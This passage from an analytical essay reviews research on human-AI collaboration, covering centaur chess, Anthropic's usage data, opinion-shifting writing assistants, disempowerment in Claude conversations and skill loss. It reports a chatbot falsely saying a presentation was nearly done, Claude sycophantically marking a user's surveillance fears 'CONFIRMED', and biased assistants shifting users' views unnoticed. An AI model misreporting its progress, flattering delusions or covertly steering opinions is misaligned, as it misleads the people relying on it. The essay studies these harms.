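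The official can fail this test and still improve the plan. Suppose $500 of the newer system, working alone, would produce a plan that scores 87. Her ten hours raise the score to 89, but spending another $500 on AI instead would have raised it to 94. Gavenčiak gives two reasons why moving a dollar from AI to a person could make a project worse. The project loses some capacity, or the person's input is noisy. Only noisy input is harmful in itself. The example illustrates lost capacity, since the official's work improves the plan by less than the AI time her salary could have bought.

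This may be enough for her job, however. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that firms will choose whatever mix of inputs gives the most output per dollar unless policy stops them. People will keep their jobs only if they contribute something irreplaceable, such as judgement, knowledge of the institution or creative direction. The essay accepts that some workers do this but doubts that most do. A council might also keep the official for reasons that engineers don't score, such as residents wanting to be able to question someone who worked on the plan.

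### Centaur chess

Chess is the usual example of a field that has been through the whole sequence. After Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted a version of the game in which each player had a computer to help. From 2005, online "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and machines. In Kasparov's account of the first one, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who had strong machines. He concluded that a weak player who worked well with a computer could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player who worked with a computer less well.

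This story, which optimists about partnership still repeat, describes only one tournament. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 analysis by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, covers all eight tournaments in the main freestyle series, from 2005 to 2008. Regan used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves in 850 performances by freestyle entrants and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have filled about half of the top places.

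Freestyle players did far better than this on one measure. When Regan ranked the performances by how often the players chose the move Stockfish preferred, freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places and 85 of the top 100. When he ranked them by the average size of their errors, freestyle entrants took just under half of the places. Perhaps they found the best move more often but made larger errors when they missed it.

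Regan used another engine, Rybka, in an earlier version of the study, but switched because many freestyle teams had also used Rybka, which might have made their moves more likely to agree with it. Even after this change, some of the teams' advantage may have come from running several engines and comparing the results, since they could use as many computers as they liked. The data suggest that centaurs were at least competitive with engines in those years, but don't show how much of this was due to the people.

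Engines have since improved so much that some people doubt whether a human partner can help at all. One reader of *Cyborg Periods* replied that a person with an engine can never be worse than the engine alone, because she can always play the move it recommends. This is true, but it doesn't show that she is useful. If she accepts every move, the team plays the same game the engine would have played without her, and a short program that copied the moves could replace her. A team that only equals its engine may therefore have no human contribution.

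This policy is also harder to follow than it sounds. The participants who judged hotel reviews could have accepted every answer too, but they didn't. Gavenčiak describes someone whose advice is much worse than the AI's in 99.9 per cent of cases. That person could still improve the result in the other 0.1 per cent, but only if somebody could reliably identify those cases.

The best argument that people still add something comes from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation lets players consult engines but requires them to decide their own moves. Jon Edwards, who won its world championship, says the key is planning, which he thinks computers do badly. In one 119-move game, he spent 38 moves forcing his opponent to push a pawn one square, a sequence he believes no computer would have considered.

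The plan worked, but the game was still a draw. Edwards apparently owed his wins in that final to an opponent who entered the wrong move and another who withdrew, and drew all his other games. Sceptics take these results as a sign that the humans no longer matter, but they could also mean that both sides now play so close to perfectly that a better plan rarely leads to a win. We would expect draws on either account, so counting them can't settle the question.

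People disagree about when human input stopped helping, and partly about what "helping" means. Critics of the claim that chess is in the AI period say that correspondence players still choose which lines the engine should examine, and look for openings that seem sound until a computer has studied them for a long time. Defenders reply that spending money on more hardware would make up for whatever the person contributes. Both could be right, since a person can improve an engine's play, but by less than a faster computer would. Freestyle players also have only an hour or two for a whole game, so human help may have stopped mattering in freestyle long before it stopped mattering in correspondence chess, if it has stopped mattering in correspondence chess at all.

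A match could provide much better evidence than the argument has so far. A correspondence chess champion would play with her usual equipment against a novice who has the same hardware and plays every move the engine suggests. The games would have to start from unbalanced positions so that fewer ended in a draw.

### Software and research in 2026

Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has extended the chess comparison to programming. He said in early 2026 that software engineering was in a "centaur phase", in which an engineer working with AI may outperform either alone. He thinks this phase may be "very brief", perhaps only a few years. Amodei sees more of this work than almost anyone, but his company also sells the AI that engineers use.

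Anthropic is one of the few companies to have published figures on how work with AI is changing. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the AI agents employees were directing worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. Individual employees' output also rose as they adopted new tools, so the company hadn't simply hired more productive people. These findings are all self-reported, and higher output from employees using AI is evidence only of augmentation.

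Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which summarises their findings, reports that the agents spend about 80 per cent of session time waiting for a person to respond. It also reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026.

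An agent waits in the same way for an answer that improves its work and for one that just says "continue". The 80 per cent is therefore evidence only that people designed the process to need a human answer, not that the answer makes the work better. If an agent sits idle for most of the day until an employee answers it, an extra hour of her time can look like the most valuable thing the company could buy, even if her answers don't improve the work. To find out whether they do, the company could let agents finish a random sample of tasks without waiting, and have reviewers compare these results with the others without knowing which were which.

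Anthropic has also published an index of how far AI has automated the company's research and development. According to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*, Claude led less than 1 per cent of this work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. "Leading" means doing a task from start to finish under human supervision. AI either led or collaborated in more than 90 per cent of the work, so it collaborated with people in roughly two-thirds. These figures also come from the company itself. One would expect such figures near the end of a cyborg period, but companies might also hand over tasks because AI is cheaper or faster, even if people would still do them better.

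Data on ordinary users show less change. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations into collaborative and automated ones. In collaborative conversations, the user learns something, gets feedback or works through a task step by step. In automated ones, the user hands the task over with little input. In November 2025, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*, 52 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai were collaborative and 45 per cent were automated. The collaborative share had risen by five percentage points since the previous report, in which automated use had been ahead. But Anthropic found that automated use was still dominant among businesses that connect Claude to their own software.

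Anthropic calls the collaborative conversations "augmentation", a confusing label here because it describes a style of working, not whether the person did better than she would have alone. That style depends heavily on the product. In the 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic found that people who wrote a blog post or article in its chat products typically went through 13 rounds of conversation. In Claude Code, its tool for longer and more independent tasks, the typical session that produced a blog post had a single human prompt. People still delegated more in Claude Code when both groups used the same model. So a fall in the collaborative share might mean that the human contribution had stopped being useful, or only that people had switched to a product in which they typically delegate more.

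The same edition reports more hopeful figures. In conversations about tasks from better-paid occupations, Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn as it did for tasks from the worst-paid ones, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic concludes that this looks more like AI complementing workers than replacing them, since people stay involved when the AI does more. That may be right, but a user could spend 13 rounds improving a blog post or trying to fix what the AI misunderstood at the start, and the number of turns doesn't distinguish between the two.

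None of these figures includes the comparison that Vaccaro and colleagues required, in which the AI also works alone on the same tasks. Without it, Amodei's claim that software engineers still improve on what AI would do by itself is plausible but unproven. The older experiments give some reason to expect that engineers will start to make results worse once AI is clearly better at the whole job, unless they learn when not to intervene.

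### Deciding what to make

Chess players, people judging hotel reviews and the engineer who scores the council's plan all have a fixed aim, so the only thing a person can add is quality. In most other work, someone also has to decide what counts as a good result.

Gavenčiak wrote that even in an AI period, people who give a well-aligned AI their preferences and feedback are a very valuable part of the system, and he wasn't sure whether his test should count that as a cyborg period or an AI period. We can resolve this by separating choosing the aim from improving the work, since people could still choose the aim even if they no longer improved the work toward any given aim.

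Suppose the council spends the whole $1,000 on the newer system but gives it no aim, so it defaults to shortening car journeys again and produces a plan that scores 94 on that measure. The same plan might score only 40 on helping residents without cars. If the official spends ten minutes writing down that the plan should serve those residents, the system can produce one that scores 94 on helping them. Her time costs about $8, while spending another $1,000 on AI without that instruction would only have shortened car journeys further.

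In this example, her contribution becomes more valuable as the AI improves. A poor system might produce much the same mediocre plan whatever she asked for, whereas a very good one will produce an excellent plan for whichever group she names. This may partly explain why, according to Wilmers and colleagues, hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and implementation. But the managers may also want judgement for checking the AI's work, which would add quality rather than direction, and their preferences don't prove that the people they hire will contribute much of either.

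Human direction may not always improve the result. Chatbots already suggest new ways to frame a problem, as Rodrik found, and a system that had read the council's earlier papers might have guessed that the plan should serve residents without cars. If it had, her ten minutes would have changed nothing. But drivers and bus passengers want different things from the same road, so even a better system can't get the aim right in the way it gets a hotel review right. It can estimate more accurately what each choice would cost, and it might persuade people to agree, but letting it choose between them wouldn't make the council's decision more accurate.

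How much work a person does is therefore a poor guide to how much she directs the result. Anthropic's index classifies a conversation as automated if the user asks Claude to edit an email and then tells it to make the email more casual. She does none of the writing, but she decides the tone. Another user might spend 13 rounds correcting the commas in a blog post, and the index would probably classify her conversation as collaborative even though the subject and argument came from Claude.

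## Whether people can tell what they contributed

A user who spends 13 rounds correcting the commas in a blog post may believe that she wrote it, even if the subject and argument came from Claude. The claim that collaboration hides a loss of agency depends on people misjudging their contributions in this way. Researchers have mostly studied what people think they contributed, because asking them is much easier than establishing what would have happened without them.

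### Feeling more capable

Regular users often feel that AI has made them more capable. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, conducted between April and July 2025. Most participants kept video diaries and then talked to the researchers for about two hours at home or at work. Participants most often reported a greater ability to shape their own lives. Charmaine, in Singapore (the names are pseudonyms), credited AI with her rapid career growth, higher pay and the respect of her male colleagues. Rhonda, an American business owner, said AI had taken her from 60 per cent of her potential to more than 80.

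Failures did little to weaken this feeling. Rhonda's chatbot promised to build a presentation for investors, confirmed several times that it had nearly finished, and then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot. Beacock and his colleagues would call this typical of people who felt they had gained agency, because they cared more about the gains than the errors. If that is right, someone's continued use of AI is weak evidence that it works for them.

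Some of the gains were surely real. One man used a photo to identify a part and fixed his door, which is easy to verify. Nobody can check whether Rhonda has reached 80 per cent of her potential. Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory, or may consist of confidence without new skills or material benefits, and that a boost now could reduce what people can do later. Several participants shared this worry. Travis, who was delighted with AI's help in analysing data, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself he was getting dumb. Participants also hadn't mistaken personal gains for political ones, since they rarely felt better able to influence the labour market, the government or the technology itself.

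The people who reported the largest gains tended to have the least stable lives. Angela, who had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends, called her chatbot her "big sister". AI may help these people most, or people who badly need help may be more likely to feel helped. Interviews can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody knows how Angela would have managed without the chatbot. Google funded the study and employed four of its nine authors.

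Even experts can misjudge whether AI speeds up their work, though speed is easier to check than potential. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of 246 tasks in code they knew well. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with AI than without it.

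The tools have changed a lot since then. In a follow-up METR published in February 2026, AI seemed to make developers faster, but METR considered the estimates unreliable because many developers wouldn't take part, or held tasks back, if they might have to work without AI. If AI does now save developers time, their belief that it does, which was false in early 2025, has become true without their getting any better at judging it. Their reluctance to work without AI doesn't settle the matter either, for the same reason that Rhonda's loyalty doesn't.

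People don't always overestimate how much AI helps. The Procter & Gamble employees who used AI produced better solutions than people working alone without it, but were less likely to expect theirs to rank in the top tenth. Both experiments also concern how much AI helped, not how much the person contributed. A developer could be quite wrong about her speed and still know exactly which lines she wrote.

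### Credit for the work

Creative professionals who use AI usually describe themselves as in charge. In *Who's driving?*, Vintar, Brglez and colleagues (2026) suspected that many were deceiving themselves. In 125 interviews that Anthropic had conducted with an AI interviewer, they noticed that people said "I am fully in charge" after describing how they had handed over large parts of a project.

The researchers first extracted short phrases about who did what, such as "I make decision" and "I use AI", and counted how often the person was the one acting and how often the AI was. The AI's share was high when people explained how AI fitted into their work, and lower when they were asked who was driving the creative decisions.

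We would expect this apparent discrepancy even if everyone had told the truth. Designers talk about AI when asked how they use it, and about decisions when asked who makes them. Vintar and colleagues also counted "I use AI" as the AI's agency, although the person is the one using it. So a designer who said "I use AI" and later "I make the decisions" would add to the discrepancy, even though both statements could be accurate.

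Their other test is more informative. Nine professionals from related fields read 120 of the interviews, with the answers about who led the work removed, and estimated how much the AI had contributed. On average they credited the AI with about 32 per cent of the ideation and 24 per cent of the authorship, though in a quarter of the interviews they put its authorship at 40 per cent or more. But only one judge assessed each field, and the judges used different standards. The design judge gave AI no authorship in any case, because the law doesn't allow it to be an author.

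The case that Vintar and her co-authors present as a large discrepancy shows how hard these judgements are. A freelance photographer used AI to add red trim and an embroidered heart to a picture of a dress, which took 15 minutes instead of several hours. The judge gave the AI 90 per cent of both ideation and authorship, while the photographer said they drove the creative decisions "most of the time". But the client had asked for the trim and the heart, and the photographer wrote precise prompts because the picture had to match a real dress. The photographer may have been right, since the AI made few of the decisions even though it produced nearly everything, but the client probably had the best claim to having directed the work.

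Vintar and her co-authors claim only weak support for their suspicion, which seems fair. The interviewer didn't ask the creators to estimate the AI's share as a number, so their answers can't be compared directly with the judges' numbers.

People can also know that they did very little and still sign the work. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, asked 30 people to each produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. Each participant wrote one postcard, edited up to 30 words of one that GPT-3 had written, chose one from three AI versions, and accepted one unchanged. They then posted all four on a website and entered any author name they liked.

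Participants judged that the three AI-assisted postcards belonged to the AI much more than the one they had written themselves did. They also felt most in control when writing, less when editing, and least when choosing or simply accepting a postcard, which fairly closely matched how much they had contributed. Yet for each kind of AI-assisted postcard, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author. Seventeen thought nobody should have to disclose AI's help. Some called the AI just a tool, and one expected people to take offence at the idea that she "couldn't be bothered" to write.

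These participants knew what they had contributed. If anyone was misled, it was the website's readers, so rules on disclosure are needed more than better self-knowledge. A postcard is very different from a transport plan, though. An official who spends three days correcting a draft has put far more work into it than someone who changes 30 words, and she may find it much harder to remember how little of the plan's direction came from her.

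### Opinions that shift during the writing

The postcards arrived as complete texts, so it was obvious who had written them, but an autocomplete tool offers a few words at a time, in the middle of a sentence the writer has already begun. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions they expressed in the post, which independent judges confirmed, and those they gave in a survey afterwards. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased.

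A larger study has since found the same thing on more contentious subjects. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The attitudes of people who wrote with the biased assistant moved towards its position. The Transmitter reports that most of them didn't notice the influence and described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced". Telling them about the bias, whether before or after, made no difference.

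This is some of the best evidence for concealment, because the researchers controlled what the assistant argued for and compared groups that otherwise differed only by chance. The writers still felt that the essay was theirs, although software had supplied part of its direction. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told AIhub that co-writing doesn't feel like persuasion to people, but like expressing their own thoughts with some help.

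Comparing groups shows that some people changed their minds, but not which ones, so a participant who insisted that the assistant had no effect on her may have been right. The description "reasonable and balanced" is also hard to interpret, since anyone the assistant had persuaded would find its suggestions reasonable. The participants answered the survey after a single writing task, so a shift in their answers might fade within days, or grow if they wrote with the same assistant every day.

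The failure of warnings suggests that the official with the transport plan can't protect herself just by knowing that her AI system is biased towards car journeys. Her opinion may have shifted with the draft, so comparing the plan with aims she wrote down beforehand would be a much stronger check than asking herself afterwards whether she agrees with it.

Researchers can also find out what people missed by telling them how the system worked. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion called Day and had 22 adults chat with it for a month. They then revealed that Day had one mode for going deeper into a subject and another for broadening the conversation. They concluded that agency in these chats is a shared experience that emerges as the two sides interact, and that participants claimed some of it by setting boundaries. These conclusions describe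 how the conversations felt but don't establish how often Day chose the subject. Researchers who build the system have a record of its strategy, so they could ask participants which side had been steering and check the answers against that record.

### Distortion in everyday conversations

In ordinary use, nobody randomly assigns people a biased assistant, so researchers have to look for signs in the conversations themselves. Sharma and colleagues did this with 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three forms of disempowerment potential. The last column below gives the number of moderate or severe conversations that the researchers grouped by theme.

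| Potential for | Moderate | Severe | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| distorted beliefs about reality | the assistant supports doubtful beliefs or gives biased information | it confirms a delusion or invents information | 7,200 |
| distorted value judgements | the user regularly lets it decide what is right or wrong | the user systematically hands over moral judgement | 7,883 |
| distorted actions | the user regularly hands over some important decisions | the user hands over many decisions in many parts of life | 13,172 |

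If these groups include every conversation with that rating, moderate and severe cases together made up about 0.5 to 0.9 per cent of conversations for each form. Severe cases alone were much rarer. The most common, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two forms each appeared at a severe level in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and his co-authors point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of the most common kind.

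Much of the problem arose in conversations on personal subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three forms, compared with about 5 per cent on society and culture or on health and wellness. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up around 40 per cent of all conversations. Most professional co-creation is probably more like software development than conversations about relationships, so these results provide little evidence about the transport plan.

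The assistant enthusiastically agreed with things users already believed more often than it made things up, which was rare. It told some people who thought they were under surveillance that this was "CONFIRMED". Users asked for more and built on what they got. When the assistant passed moral judgement, users had nearly always requested it. The assistant was therefore not taking decisions away from reluctant people. The researchers acknowledge that the pattern may reflect a robust human wish to defer, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself.

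They also measured four conditions that might make harm more likely: emotional attachment to the AI, reliance on it, treating it as an authority, and personal vulnerability. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Disempowerment potential generally became more common as each condition became more severe. This makes Angela's story less reassuring, because the people who feel most empowered by AI may include those it is most likely to mislead. But the two studies looked at different people, and neither measured both how empowered people felt and how likely AI was to mislead them.

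### From potential to actual harm

Suppose a man asks Claude for a message ending a relationship and sends it word for word. Under the definition that Sharma and his co-authors use, he isn't disempowered if the message expresses what he meant, but he is if it is crueller than he intended, because his action then no longer matches his values. The transcript could be identical in both cases because it doesn't show his values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to the position of a doctor. Even a good doctor, who doesn't disempower patients, has the potential to do so because he or she controls their treatment and much of what they know about it.

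The researchers found signs of actual harm for distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and for distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, but none for value judgements. They think the true figures are probably higher, since people who regret a message may never come back to tell the chatbot. But the rates are so low that if the classifier wrongly flagged only one conversation in 10,000, those errors would account for more than half of the apparent cases of distorted action.

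The most direct evidence of whether people can tell what they contributed is what users wrote afterwards. Some who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude regretted it at once, writing "It wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition. They noticed the loss of agency only after acting. But most users who had come to believe a conspiracy theory still believed it, even when they had ended relationships or lost money because of it.

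The ratings fit this pattern. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion scored above average for all three forms. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, those with distorted beliefs still scored above average, while those with distorted actions or value judgements scored well below it. This may be evidence that people can recognise a message that isn't theirs but not a false belief, though some of the difference follows from the method. The researchers used regret as one sign of distorted actions, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs up. Anyone who recognised a belief as false also wouldn't count as having adopted it.

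The high ratings could matter if companies train their models on them. Sharma and his co-authors tested a standard preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will favour. They used 360 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply. Picking the answer the model scored highest, from as many as 32, did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

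In the same rated sample, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before June, but a new model alone would more likely have caused a sudden jump than a rise lasting months. A shift towards personal subjects can't explain all of the increase, because the share also rose within those subjects. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users may also have complained less about failed tasks as the models made fewer basic mistakes, which would increase the share of troubling conversations in the sample even if they were no more common overall. The researchers don't claim to know which explanation is right.

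Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, so this is partly a company's study of its own product. The company's own models rated the conversations, which outsiders can't inspect. The results are unflattering enough that a cover-up seems unlikely, but readers have to trust the company about what it counted. The other two authors had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose theory these findings could support. The classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated everything mild would be within one level of every rating except severe. The researchers published their prompts, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own chatbots.

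### Whether people judge human partners better

People also misjudge their share when they work with other people. Vintar and her co-authors cite the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly, who argued that we exaggerate our own part in joint work because we remember it more easily than anyone else's. Perhaps a writer who overestimates her part in an AI-assisted essay would do the same with a human co-author, in which case AI isn't the cause of her error.

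Answering this requires comparing AI and human partners on the same task, which few studies do. In a second experiment, Draxler and colleagues gave 96 people postcards supposedly written for them by an AI system or by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. All the texts came from the same AI-generated set, so only the description differed. Participants were more inclined to say that a text belonged to Sasha than to the AI. But the mismatch between whose text they thought it was and whom they named as its author was also larger for Sasha. In this small task, at least, people took undeserved credit from a supposed human more readily than from a machine, which supports the reply. However, the participants knew they hadn't written the text, so the experiment doesn't show whether people are equally good at noticing subtler help.

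Evidence about influence points the other way. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI system with a built-in bias. They changed their answer about 33 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and only 0.3 per cent of the time when it agreed. The researchers also found that exchanges between people amplified bias less than exchanges with AI did. Judging faces is far simpler than writing a policy, but comparing human and AI influence in this way could show that AI is a special problem.

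The other studies can't rule out that the same problems arise with human collaborators, because none of them measured human collaboration for comparison. METR compared working with AI to working without it. This showed that developers misjudged AI's effect, but they might have misjudged a human assistant's effect just as badly. Vintar and her co-authors asked their judges to imagine how they would credit a human collaborator, but didn't have them assess real human teams. Sharma and his co-authors had no comparable set of conversations with friends, who also draft messages that people later regret sending.

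Even if people misjudge their own share equally with human and AI partners, a human partner can correct them. When two colleagues each claim 70 per cent of a report, at least one of them is wrong, and they will probably find out when they discuss whose name goes first. An AI system normally doesn't claim credit, so a person who overestimates her part may never hear anyone disagree.

Software can, however, keep a better record than colleagues usually do. A log could show which sentences the official wrote, which suggestions she accepted and which route maps she rejected. Researchers could ask her to estimate her share of several plans, some made with an AI system and some with a human consultant using the same software, and check her estimates against the log. They would learn a good deal about who produced and selected the material, but who directed the work would be harder to trace. If she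 asked for a plan for residents without cars, the log would show her request but not whether the idea was hers or came from last week's conversation with the same system.

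## Whether the form of collaboration protects human skill

A log may not show whose idea a transport plan was, but having the official write or judge a plan without the system would directly test what she can still do. If she does this worse than she did before she had AI, she has lost capacity, however good her assisted plans have become.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, expresses the change as

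ΔK = K₁ − K₀,

where K₀ is what a person can do unaided at the start and K₁ is what she can do unaided after a period of working with AI, including on new problems and after a delay. AI companies' usage data contain neither quantity. They record the assisted work, which can improve while ΔK is negative. There is some reason to expect this. Recalling a fact or finding one's own mistake makes practice feel harder, and psychologists have found that such difficulties often make learning last longer. An assistant that removes the difficulty may remove some of the learning too.

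### Pupils with two kinds of assistant

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this on nearly a thousand pupils. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, across about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some pupils practised without AI, some with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and some with GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints instead of the answer. Then everyone took a test without AI.

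For every 10 practice problems that pupils without AI got right, those with GPT Base got about 15 right and those with GPT Tutor about 23. On the test, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had practised without AI. Bastani and colleagues found that pupils had used GPT Base as a "crutch".

The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this harm, but the pupils' higher practice marks did not reflect extra learning. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* notes that the tutored pupils only matched those who had practised alone. A teacher who saw only the practice sheets would have thought that both AI groups were learning more. The pupils apparently misjudged their progress too. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education* reports that those who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their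 learning.

The two assistants ran on the same model, so the trial is good evidence that design matters, but it is weaker evidence that GPT Tutor is harmless. Fan notes that the researchers detected no deficit in the GPT Tutor group, which suggests that safeguards help but does not establish it. The trial also covered only one school, one subject and a few lessons.

### Learning to program with AI

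Professionals also have to learn new things, usually while trying to finish a job. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it as fast as they could. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, that covered the concepts involved, reading code and finding errors in it.

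On average, the programmers who used AI learned a good deal less and saved very little time. They scored 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the group without AI, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper itself reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

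Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
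| asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as programmers with no AI. The other twelve averaged about 33 per cent. The participants chose their own patterns, and perhaps the more curious or able ones chose to ask about concepts and would have done well anyway, so the difference doesn't show that anyone can use AI safely by asking for explanations. The groups are also tiny, and the 86 per cent figure comes from two people.

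Still, neither staying busy nor typing out the code was enough to ensure learning. The people who kept asking the assistant to fix their code sent it between 5 and 15 queries, took longest and learned least. Participants who copied out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it. Likewise, an official who retypes a draft in her own words may learn nothing about bus networks.

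Getting stuck seems to have helped. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, while the typical AI user ran into only one. To fix some of the errors, people had to work out how Trio handles unfinished operations, which was one of the quiz topics. The largest gap between the groups was in finding errors, though Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison. If this result holds up, it weakens the hope that people can stop writing code and still be able to check it.

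The experiment lasted about an hour and the quiz followed immediately, so it can't show what happens over a career. Participants also had less reason to master Trio than they would in a real job. The assistant only answered questions, and Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents that do the work themselves, because composing a query at least makes people think about the task. They did not test this or compare the assistant with help from a colleague.

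### Later and larger studies

No exact replication of the Trio experiment has settled the question, but Fan's review covers several related studies, some with longer follow-ups, and they do not all agree. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant and found that it *raised* scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a later supervised test taken without AI. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

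In trials with 1,222 people, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that AI improved people's work at the time but reduced what they could do afterwards by about 0.42 standard deviations on average. The harm fell mainly on people who asked for solutions when they could have asked for hints. The longest follow-up is Barcaui's (2025), in which 120 people studied with a chatbot or by traditional means and took a surprise test 45 days later. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

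AI can also help people build a skill without exercising it for them. In a trial of 968 people, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had participants practise responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts and guided them. Participants improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures.

People tend to keep or gain skill when they do the thinking and lose it when the AI does, and this pattern is consistent enough to take seriously. But Fan notes that only three of the experiments she reviews randomly assigned the kind of help, and none controlled how people used it. Someone given a tutor that offers only hints may click through them without thinking, and someone given an AI that writes everything may check each line. So the studies support choosing a better design, but the idea that skill depends on who does the thinking remains a very plausible explanation of why better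 designs work.

### Doctors who already had the skill

Experts might lose skills they already have, while pupils and programmers new to a library are failing to gain them. The best-known evidence of experts losing skills comes from Poland. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four centres, in the three months before or after the centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths. In these examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of cases before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after it, when they were using AI for some patients and not for others.

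If the system caused the fall, a few months of using it reduced experts' detection rate by about a fifth. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never had AI. The later patients may have had fewer growths, or the doctors may have been busier and looked less carefully. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors had lost some of their skill at spotting growths or paid less attention when the system wasn't there to flag them. Attention might return in a week, whereas a lost skill might take much longer to rebuild.

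### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

At work, people mostly choose for themselves how to use AI. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 to recommend one of several brands and write a memo to the chief executive. Nobody told the consultants how to work with the AI, and from nearly 5,000 exchanges the researchers identified three ways they worked with it.

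Sixty per cent were *cyborgs*, who worked with the AI on every part of the task, gave it roles to play, argued with it and pointed out contradictions. "Cyborg" here describes a working style, not a field's cyborg period, so a cyborg could work in a field where AI alone would do better. Fourteen per cent were *centaurs*, who ran the analysis themselves and used the AI for particular jobs, such as explaining a method or polishing their own text. The remaining 27 per cent (the shares are rounded) were *self-automators*, who gave the AI the data and instructions and accepted its output with few or no changes.

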